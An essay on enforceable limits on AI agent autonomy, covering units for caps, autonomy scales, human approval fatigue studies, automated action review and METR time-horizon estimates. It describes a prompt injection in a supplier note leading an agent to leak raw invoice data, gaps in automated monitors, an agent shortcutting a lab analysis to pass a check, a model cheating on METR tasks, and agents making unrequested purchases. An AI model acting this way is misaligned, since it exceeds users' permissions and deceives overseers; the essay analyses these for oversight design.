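# Enforceable Limits on the Autonomy of AI Agents: Time, Actions, Reversibility, Money and Access

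## What a limit on an agent's autonomy is, and what makes it enforceable

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages, editing records or making payments, whereas a chatbot without tools only produces text. An autonomy cap is a rule that limits how much an agent may do before a human has to decide something. A company can set a cap for its own software, and some people want the law to set caps for everyone. *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* (2026), an opinion piece in Common Dreams, asks US lawmakers for "enforceable limits on agent authority". Every cap needs a threshold, which is the value at which it takes effect, and a unit, which causes most of the difficulty. The unit is the quantity or category in which the cap is written, such as minutes of unsupervised work, dollars or kinds of action.

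Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading AI companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and use of tools. A law that relied on the word "agent" would be open to the same disagreement. For a large study of their customers' agents, Anthropic's researchers adopted a definition based on whether the model has tools. This avoids most of the disagreement, because anyone with access to the software can check whether a model has tools. It also provides a natural unit to count, the tool call, which is one request by the agent to use one tool and is usually the smallest action that a log records.

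Suppose a mid-sized manufacturer uses an agent to process the invoices it receives by email. The agent reads the supplier and amount on each invoice, looks for a matching order, updates the supplier's record if an address or bank account has changed, writes to the supplier about any discrepancy, and pays through the company's bank. The manufacturer is the deployer, the party that puts the agent to work. Another firm, the developer, built the model. The agent can do harm through ordinary mistakes, such as paying the same invoice twice, or believing a forged email about new bank details and sending next month's payments to a thief.

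### Autonomy, capability and access

Capability is what a model can do when allowed to try. Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a human directing or approving what it does. The manufacturer's accounts manager might have the agent prepare every payment and wait for a signature, let it pay regular suppliers without approval, or leave it running all night. The model's capability is the same in all three cases. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework written at ExxonMobil, compares this to an office, where an employee may be able to do a task but still need approval first. In this framework, capability sets the maximum autonomy a company might grant, and the company chooses a level at or below it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make independently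 of capability.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks its user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The same product thus ran with very different autonomy depending on the user, and Anthropic concludes that autonomy is a property of a deployment, not a fixed property of a model. A limit on autonomy therefore has to apply to the deployment too, because testing the model before release cannot show how much autonomy a user will give it.

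System access covers all the systems, data and credentials that an agent can use, directly or through others it can reach. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls roughly this the "action space" and distinguishes it from autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses four deployments to show that the two can vary independently. In the first, a model summarises text that a person gives it, so access and autonomy are both low. In the second, an official triggers every step, but the steps include updating a government database or sending a formal notice, so access is wide and autonomy low. The third agent scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings with almost no supervision, but it cannot alter any official record. The fourth carries a procurement or contract filing from start to finish, writing to authoritative records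 while a human watches.

The invoice agent, if it runs unsupervised, belongs with that last case, which Safin and Balta consider the hardest to put into practice. They also point out that the two dimensions constrain each other, because an agent should have access to less when a human has less chance to correct it. The manufacturer could therefore make its agent much safer by taking away the bank credentials, even without adding an approval step.

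### Two purposes that pull towards different units

Most proposed caps aim to prevent harm, but some aim to slow the handover of work to machines while models become more capable. The clearest cases concern AI research itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for capabilities to advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that US congressman Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

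The invoice agent shows why one unit may not serve both aims. Suppose it handles 1,000 invoices a month, of which 30 exceed $20,000. A rule that sends those 30 to a human guards against the largest losses, but it barely limits delegation because the agent still handles 97% of the invoices. A rule that human clerks must process half of all invoices does slow the handover of work, but the agent could still send $400,000 to a forged account if the invoice fell in its half.

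A company can reasonably relax a cap meant to prevent harm once the agent proves reliable, but a cap meant to slow delegation has to stay in place then, because reliability makes handing over work more attractive. Delegation can also grow without better models. Anthropic found that users gave its models less autonomy in practice than the models could handle, so people could delegate more to the models they already have.

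### Five tests for a unit

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) observes that the field has no standard way to measure degrees of autonomy, and warns that rules without gradations will treat very different agents alike. Regulators of AI models faced a similar problem and settled on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is a useful measure because it correlates with risk, it is cheap to measure, developers cannot easily get around it, and outsiders such as cloud companies can verify it.

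An autonomy cap needs much the same from its unit, with more weight on responsibility, because several firms usually stand behind one agent. The five tests are these:

- someone other than the party it binds can observe it;
- it points to one responsible party;
- it is costly to game, gaming being to meet the wording of a cap while defeating its purpose;
- it rises and falls with expected harm;
- it keeps its meaning as models get faster and cheaper.

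A rule that no deployer may run an agent session longer than an hour would be unenforceable if the model's developer had to check compliance, because the developer can't reliably observe sessions. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to link the separate requests that customers' software sends to its models into sessions, so only the deployer can say how long one lasted. Deployers also have a reason not to monitor closely. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) notes that a firm with thin monitoring can plausibly claim ignorance, while thorough monitoring removes that excuse and creates a duty to intervene.

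The rule "No agent shall make a purchase its user did not want" doesn't specify who must prevent the purchase. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, imagine a user who asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have withheld the agent's ability to make purchases, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one human or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. If a rule bound whoever issues the payment credentials, it would at least be clear whom to turn to first.

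A limit is easiest to game when the party it binds also does the measuring. For example, suppose a rule forbade any action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm. The manufacturer would have to estimate that chance and would have an incentive to make the estimate low. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises this objection to thresholds defined by estimated risk, but still favours using them to inform decisions, though not to determine them.

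A limit of 200 tool calls a day doesn't track harm, because opening a PDF counts as much as changing a supplier's bank account. A limit based only on autonomy would fail too. Anthropic had its model Claude score nearly a million tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and grouped similar calls together. Automated health checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The scores are a model's judgements, useful mainly for comparison, and some of the actions may have been simulations. Even so, a cap on autonomy alone would block the low-risk health checks before it blocked the riskier chemical handling.

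The last test identifies limits that weaken as technology improves. Thirty minutes of unsupervised work is a clear limit when it is written, but the developer may then release a faster version of the model. Anthropic's Fast Mode for one of its models generates output 2.5 times as quickly, so thirty minutes can hold as much output as seventy-five did before. Subagents, helpers that work at the same time on parts of a task, increase the output further. In both cases the limit weakens without anyone breaking the rule. Limits on training compute weaken more slowly, as better algorithms reach a given capability with fewer operations. Heim and Koessler class this as gradual progress, distinct from circumvention, but the regulator still has to keep revising the limit.

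These tests conflict. Heim and Koessler concede that the measures that track risk most closely, such as risk estimates and capability evaluations, are also much harder to obtain. They propose using compute mainly as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. An autonomy cap is harder to use this way because it has to stop the agent or send for a human, and a cap set in a crude unit will then block useful work or allow a bad payment.

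### Whether to have caps at all

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue for an absolute limit on agents' autonomy. They rank systems by how much the model controls what the program does, from a model whose output the software only prints to one that writes and runs new code. The human has less control at each level. They then examine how giving the system more control affects fourteen values, including accuracy, efficiency, privacy and safety. They find that both benefits and risks grow for efficiency, and that risks grow for privacy, safety and security.

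Mitchell and colleagues argue that actions that look safe one at a time can combine into something harmful, and that errors cascade through a long chain of steps. An agent that operates a computer the way a person does may set off no warning when it deletes files or spends money. An agent with a bank connection for routine purchases, like the invoice agent, could drain the account. Below the top level of autonomy, developers control what code the agent can use and can, for example, block its contact with third parties. An agent that creates its own code can open breaches that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should build systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints", and they prefer semi-autonomous ones. They reply to people who hope for artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human abilities, that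 humans should keep some control over that too. They cite a 1980 false alarm in which US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way and only human cross-checking revealed the error.

The premise that risk rises with autonomy seems sound if it means that the same job, with the same access, becomes more dangerous when fewer people can stop it. Anthropic's harmless but highly autonomous monitors do not refute it, because people may well hand over the safe jobs first. But the evidence is a review of products and literature, not a count of accidents, and the line that Mitchell and colleagues draw is harder to defend than the premise. Their definition refers to code "beyond predefined constraints", while their table of levels puts any agent that creates and executes new code at the top, which would include ordinary programming agents. The invoice agent writes no code, so it stays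 below the top level even if it pays every supplier with nobody watching. Anyone who accepts the premise would still need limits that apply below the top level.

Others would regulate the outcomes of an agent's actions rather than the actions themselves. (Anthropic objects to rules that require humans to approve every action.) Outcome rules are attractive because a regulator only has to check whether the firm achieved the required result, however autonomous the agent was. Reed and colleagues give the example of the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence, reasoning that whoever deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

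In practice, outcome rules are less strict than they appear. Regulators publish guidance, and a firm that followed it often only has to put things right for the future. The firm's main duty is then to run a decent system of internal controls. Since no system prevents every failure, regulators find it hard to justify a heavy penalty for an isolated one. Reed and colleagues describe the resulting standard as something like due diligence, stricter than reasonable care but well short of an absolute duty.

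Liability has a similar appeal, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests placing it on those who design, deploy and supervise agents. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, Senator Mark Warner's proposal would add a federal registry of trusted agents and have agents act like fiduciaries, in their users' interest. Liability depends heavily on foreseeability, since courts do not usually hold people responsible for what they could not have expected. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues persuasively that after so many published incidents, a deployer ought to know that agents sometimes take unauthorised and irreversible actions, so their unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. By this reasoning, a payment to a forged account would probably count as foreseeable.

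It is unclear whether liability changes anyone's behaviour. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that making a human pay deters nothing where nobody could practicably have prevented the harm. Insurance would compensate the victim, but *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that insurance alone invites carelessness unless liability depends on steps such as verifying the agent's constraints. Limits on the agent would then become part of the policy terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves open whether existing liability law suits AI, because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice.

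Liability is the wrong tool for slowing delegation, because nobody has grounds to sue over an invoice agent that never makes a mistake, even if it has replaced many clerks.

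## Autonomy levels and what counts as human supervision

A limit below full autonomy needs some way to describe the steps in between, and several researchers have proposed scales for this. A cap could then name the highest step an agent may reach. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the role that the agent's user plays. For the manufacturer's invoice agent, with a clerk as its user, the levels would look roughly like this:

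| Level | Role of the user | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk processes the invoices and asks the agent for help, for example to find a matching order. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent share out the work, and the clerk can edit or take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the clerk's advice on matters such as a supplier who often overcharges. |
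| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the clerk only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something that requires a signature. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays every supplier by itself, while the clerk can read the log and switch the agent off. |

The user has fewer means of control at each higher level of autonomy. A collaborator can take over the agent's work, a consultant can only comment and request changes, and an observer can only switch the agent off. The essay accepts that the risks of the top level may outweigh its benefits in most cases. It makes exceptions for work so complicated that human involvement makes the result worse, and for closed environments, such as simulations, where mistakes cannot affect the outside world.

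### Older scales and newer ones

Such scales are much older than AI agents. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remote-controlled undersea vehicles at MIT, published one with ten levels. Its fifth and sixth levels draw a distinction that the approver role blurs. At the fifth, the computer acts only if the human approves. At the sixth, it tells the human in advance and acts unless the human stops it. If an accounts manager is at lunch when a payment comes up, the payment waits at the fifth level but goes through at the sixth.

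SAE International, an engineering standards body, rates driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises constantly. At level 3, the driver may look away but has to take over when the car signals. The level depends on what the driver is required to do, so a level 2 car remains level 2 even if its driver falls asleep.

The ExxonMobil framework divides both capability and permission into five levels. Zheng and colleagues name the permitted levels after the human's part: "hands on", "instructions on", "eyes on", "mind on" and "mind off". They describe two systems in use, both of which run one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this unsupervised, but a person has to approve the consequential repairs because a bad repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers judge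 the condition of oil and gas wells. It could carry out tasks but only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well.

A single scale of autonomy also hides differences between agents at the same level. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) treats an agent's authority as having many dimensions, such as resources, spending limits, delegation and approvals. One grant of authority is smaller than another only if it is no more permissive in any dimension. Suppose one invoice agent can pay up to $5,000 but not edit bank details, while another can edit bank details but not make payments. Neither has less authority than the other, so the two can't be ranked. If both ask a human about everything else, both would be at level 4, even though the agent that edits bank details could do far more damage after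 reading a forged email.

### Autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also proposes autonomy certificates, digital documents that would set the highest level on the paper's scale at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. An outside body would issue the certificate to the developer. This could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or a company.

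To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. If the agent passed, the certificate would go into its metadata, where other developers and agents could read it. If it failed, the developer would have to revise the agent or the case. Any change to the agent's specifications or environment could invalidate the certificate and require a renewal, though renewals for minor changes might be quick.

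Renewal would be awkward in practice because the developer holds the certificate but may never hear of changes to the agent's environment, such as the manufacturer connecting its invoice agent to the payroll system. The scheme would need to require deployers either to report such changes or to hold the certificate themselves.

In the essay's proposed test, an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help and rates as level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If it falls short, a standby user gives the kind of help typical of level 4, such as approvals and rejections, then the kind typical of level 3, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. The least help needed to reach it determines the agent's level.

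This procedure has trouble separating autonomy from capability, which the scale was meant to do. An agent that pays invoices without ever asking a human, and gets one in ten wrong, could fail the unaided round and receive a lower rating than a more accurate agent. The assisted evaluation measures what an agent will do well, but setting a cap requires knowing what it will do without a human.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that assessors read the code that runs an agent and score it against a taxonomy, without running the agent. This is cheaper and safer, and it could show whether the software can make a payment before a human responds. Feng, McDonald and Zhang consider code inspection a useful preliminary step, but object that it does not capture how the user and the agent interact.

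### Why a level is not yet a threshold

Suppose the invoice agent holds a level 4 certificate and sends every payment above $20,000 to the accounts manager for approval. The manager approves all 30 payments in a minute. The certificate is still accurate, because the agent asked for approval each time. But the manager has behaved like an observer, and a forged invoice would have been paid.

Each autonomy level defines a role for a human, so a rule based on levels has to establish that someone performs that role. A developer can prove that an agent stops and waits for a person, but neither the developer nor the issuer of a certificate can prove anything about that person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions at level 4. It also says that a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous carries a similar risk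 to a level 5 agent.

The value of a cap at level 4 therefore depends on how often people stop bad requests. Several researchers measured this in 2026.

### How often people stop a dangerous request

The largest of these experiments comes from Anthropic. In August 2026 the company made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. In this mode, an AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change.

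A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so no dangerous command ran.

The testers stopped the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts. The check's performance did not change with session length.

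In this experiment, adding human review to the automated check would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943, because the testers stopped just six of the 116 commands that the check missed.

Security researchers call the decline over a session approval fatigue, and Anthropic sees signs of it in ordinary use as well. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but the rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most prompts concern safe commands and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The comparison with plans is more informative, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. The two rates don't measure the same thing, because rejecting a plan often just means preferring another approach, but the same people evidently do read and object when they have something substantial to review.

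Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work, so the check may not explain the whole gap. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, which are presumably much worse than average.

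The experiment's tasks were artificial, and the testers had no stake in the code and nothing to lose by approving. An accounts manager who could be fired for approving a fraudulent payment would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer prompts, because longer runs mean more use of a product it sells. Its *Running auto mode in production* advertises that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The independent developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

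Two smaller studies without vendor backing found that people did much better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven.

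Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one case, which could also arise with the invoice agent, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the filename looks ordinary. If the prompt shows only the next action, the reviewer sees no reason to object, because the violation lies in where the file's contents came from.

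Hossain and colleagues gave four groups of 20 people different amounts of information. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the bad requests. Showing the exact details of the action lowered this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps lowered it to 32.5%. The last group saw the same facts as in the log, but organized around the consequence of the action, with links to the steps that led to it, and approved 24.2%. This last drop could be due to chance, but the overall drop is large.

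| Study | Reviewers | Bad requests per reviewer | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers at work on coding tasks | 1 in a session that could exceed 50 prompts | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, evidence arranged by consequence | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

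The bad requests differed too much between the studies for a strict comparison. Some people may have been happy to have the lounge pass, whereas nobody wants a destructive command. Still, the conditions suggest why Anthropic's testers did so badly. Participants in the two smaller studies only had to review requests, and at least a third of those requests were bad. Anthropic's testers were trying to code, and met one bad request in a long run of harmless ones. Real deployments are more like Anthropic's test. If one invoice in a thousand is a forgery, the manufacturer should expect its manager's detection rate to be nearer the bottom of the table than the top, although higher stakes would raise it.

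Better prompts also take longer to read. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with an ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the best one. The extra time would add up to less than nine minutes a month for a manager approving 30 large payments, but almost an hour per session for a programmer with 200 prompts. Programmers already avoid much shorter delays. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, some to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the request. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

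Having people decide in advance does not obviously solve the problem. A third group in Yan's study set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the simulated day, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Their average blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed every action without any rules.

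Software that learns from past approvals could make matters worse by treating approvals given out of fatigue as standing permission. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they handle permission requests. They found that scrutiny varies with trust, time pressure and the importance of the task, and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

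### Whether the law should require approval

Anthropic had opposed mandatory approval before it ran the experiment. In its February 2026 study of how people use agents, Anthropic said it was "too early to mandate specific interaction patterns". It argued that requiring humans to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should ask whether humans can monitor the agent and intervene.

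As Claude Code users gain experience, they approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to monitoring the work overall and stepping in when needed.

The August experiment supports the case against approving every action, but the evidence that monitoring works is weaker. When Anthropic classified why people interrupted Claude, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These interruptions show that people pay attention to whether the work is going well, but not that they would notice a dangerous action in time. Anthropic also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because users can test the result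 before releasing it. Users can't run a similar test before an agent pays a thief.

"In a position to intervene" is also a demanding condition. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the system, can see enough of what it does and have enough control over it. Without these, a pause button or an approval prompt does not provide real oversight. They cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to solve a small puzzle about the birthplaces of US presidents. Anyone checking the agents' work would have had to read 7,230 words.

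Passi and Singh also spent time in a biology laboratory that tests agents on routine analysis. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging the figures for each fly and then for the group. Instead, it used the figures for a single fly. That fly was close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they retraced the agent's steps. Someone who watched only the results would have seen no reason to intervene. Passi and Singh add that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent.

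Anthropic is right that a click is poor evidence of supervision, but its conditions are much harder for a regulator to verify. An inspector can search the manufacturer's records for a human approval next to every large payment, but to establish that the manager could have intervened, they would have to find out what the manager understood, what was on the screen and how much time there was to react. A company could install a dashboard that nobody opens and claim to meet the standard.

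Anthropic's experiment suggests testing the supervision directly. A rule could require deployers to plant harmless fake requests among the real ones and ensure that reviewers stop more than a set share of them. Companies could still choose between approval prompts, monitoring or a mixture. Someone other than the deployer would have to supply the fakes, because a deployer would be tempted to make them obvious. The fakes would also have to be rare, because a reviewer who expects a fake every hour will be more alert than one who expects a forgery once a year. An inspector would then need many reviewers or a long period to get a reliable figure for the share of fakes stopped, so the method suits large deployments better than a single accounts office.

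The products have moved away from requiring human approval for each action. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November. A law that required such approval would now have to reverse that default.

### Whether another AI can be the supervisor

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which sets out the five-level scale, defines a user as a human or an AI that makes the initial request, so an agent that waits for another model's approval could rate as level 4 with no person involved. This definition makes sense for describing systems of many agents, but in a legal cap it would let a company meet a supervision requirement by adding a second model.

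Automated review is spreading beyond Anthropic. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a similar feature at Cursor, which also makes a programming agent. The paper gives the same reason for the feature, that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. How far such a check can replace a person depends on how it works and where it fails.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, as do edits inside the user's project. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision on every other action, erring towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the model reviews that action again, this time reasoning at length. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway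 it towards a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and turn to the human.

The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

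Because the check is not given the documents the agent reads, it often cannot determine where a detail came from. Anthropic gives the example of a job number that the user never mentioned, which the agent might have looked up or made up. A new bank account number would pose the same problem for the invoice agent. If the clerk had asked the agent to keep suppliers' records up to date, a similar check might treat a number from a forged email as an ordinary update, because it would have no way to trace the number to that email.

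Anthropic wrote at the time that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is consistent with the August results. Someone who closely reviews three important changes a week is in a very different situation from a tester facing a fiftieth prompt, and may well do better than the check.

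When difficult cases are passed to a human, the outcome is again subject to human error. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model first reviewed the assistant's 18 actions and sent only the doubtful ones to the participants. These included all seven unrequested actions and three legitimate ones. The participants, who had the final say, still approved 46% of the unrequested actions.

Whether AI review should count as supervision depends on the purpose of the cap. If the cap is meant to prevent harm, it seems reasonable to give credit for a check that catches most dangerous actions, provided that someone other than the vendor measures how many it misses on the kind of work the agent does. Results from programming tasks are little guide to how well a check catches forged invoices. A check that meets this condition is a safeguard, but it doesn't reduce the agent's autonomy, because no human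 directs or approves what the agent does. If the cap is meant to slow the handover of work to machines, AI review should not count at all, because it hands over the reviewer's job as well.

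## Limits on how long an agent works unsupervised

If only people count as supervisors, a cap could require a person to check on the agent at regular intervals. A one-hour limit is easy to understand, and most software already records when it acts. But "an hour of work" can mean three different things for an agent.

A cap on unsupervised work could limit elapsed time, human working time or the number of steps. Elapsed time runs from one human input to the next. If a clerk starts the invoice agent at 9:00 and next looks at it at 10:00, the agent has run unsupervised for 60 minutes, regardless of what it did. Human working time is how long a person would have needed for the same work. If the agent handled 30 invoices that would each take a clerk six minutes, it did three hours of human work in that hour. A step count is the number of tool calls, which might be 300 for the same 30 invoices.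 As agents get faster, they fit more human working time and more steps into the same elapsed time.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known figures for how long agents can work are given in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from the evaluation group METR, introduced the time horizon, which is how long humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

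METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an estimate where METR has no reliable timings. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. One way to write it is:

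p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. For a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1, the curve predicts 80% success on 30-minute tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks.

Few employers would leave an agent alone with work it gets wrong half the time, so a cap based on horizons would need a much higher success rate, which is hard to measure. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length, which the curve doesn't show. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that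 length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR warns that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. METR also counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By that definition, the invoice agent's month of work is a six-minute task, so a rule against unsupervised tasks longer than an hour would never affect it. A cap in human working time would have to add up all the work between check-ins.

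### Models have outgrown the test

Recent horizon estimates are too uncertain to serve as legal thresholds. In March 2026, Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test has few very long tasks, and METR often has to guess how long they would take a person. In January, it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Since May, METR's public chart has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

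Cheating adds to the uncertainty. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's three results for the model's time horizon: about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these robust. A law with a 24-hour threshold would have covered or exempted the model depending on how METR scored the cheating.

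METR has reported no precise time horizon for some of the strongest models. In June 2026, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. Its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 relied mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. METR (2026) concluded from this evidence that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

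The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In March, METR reported that correcting a single modelling mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than two-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. These problems matter more to regulators than to forecasters, because a regulator has to decide whether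 a particular model is above or below a threshold.

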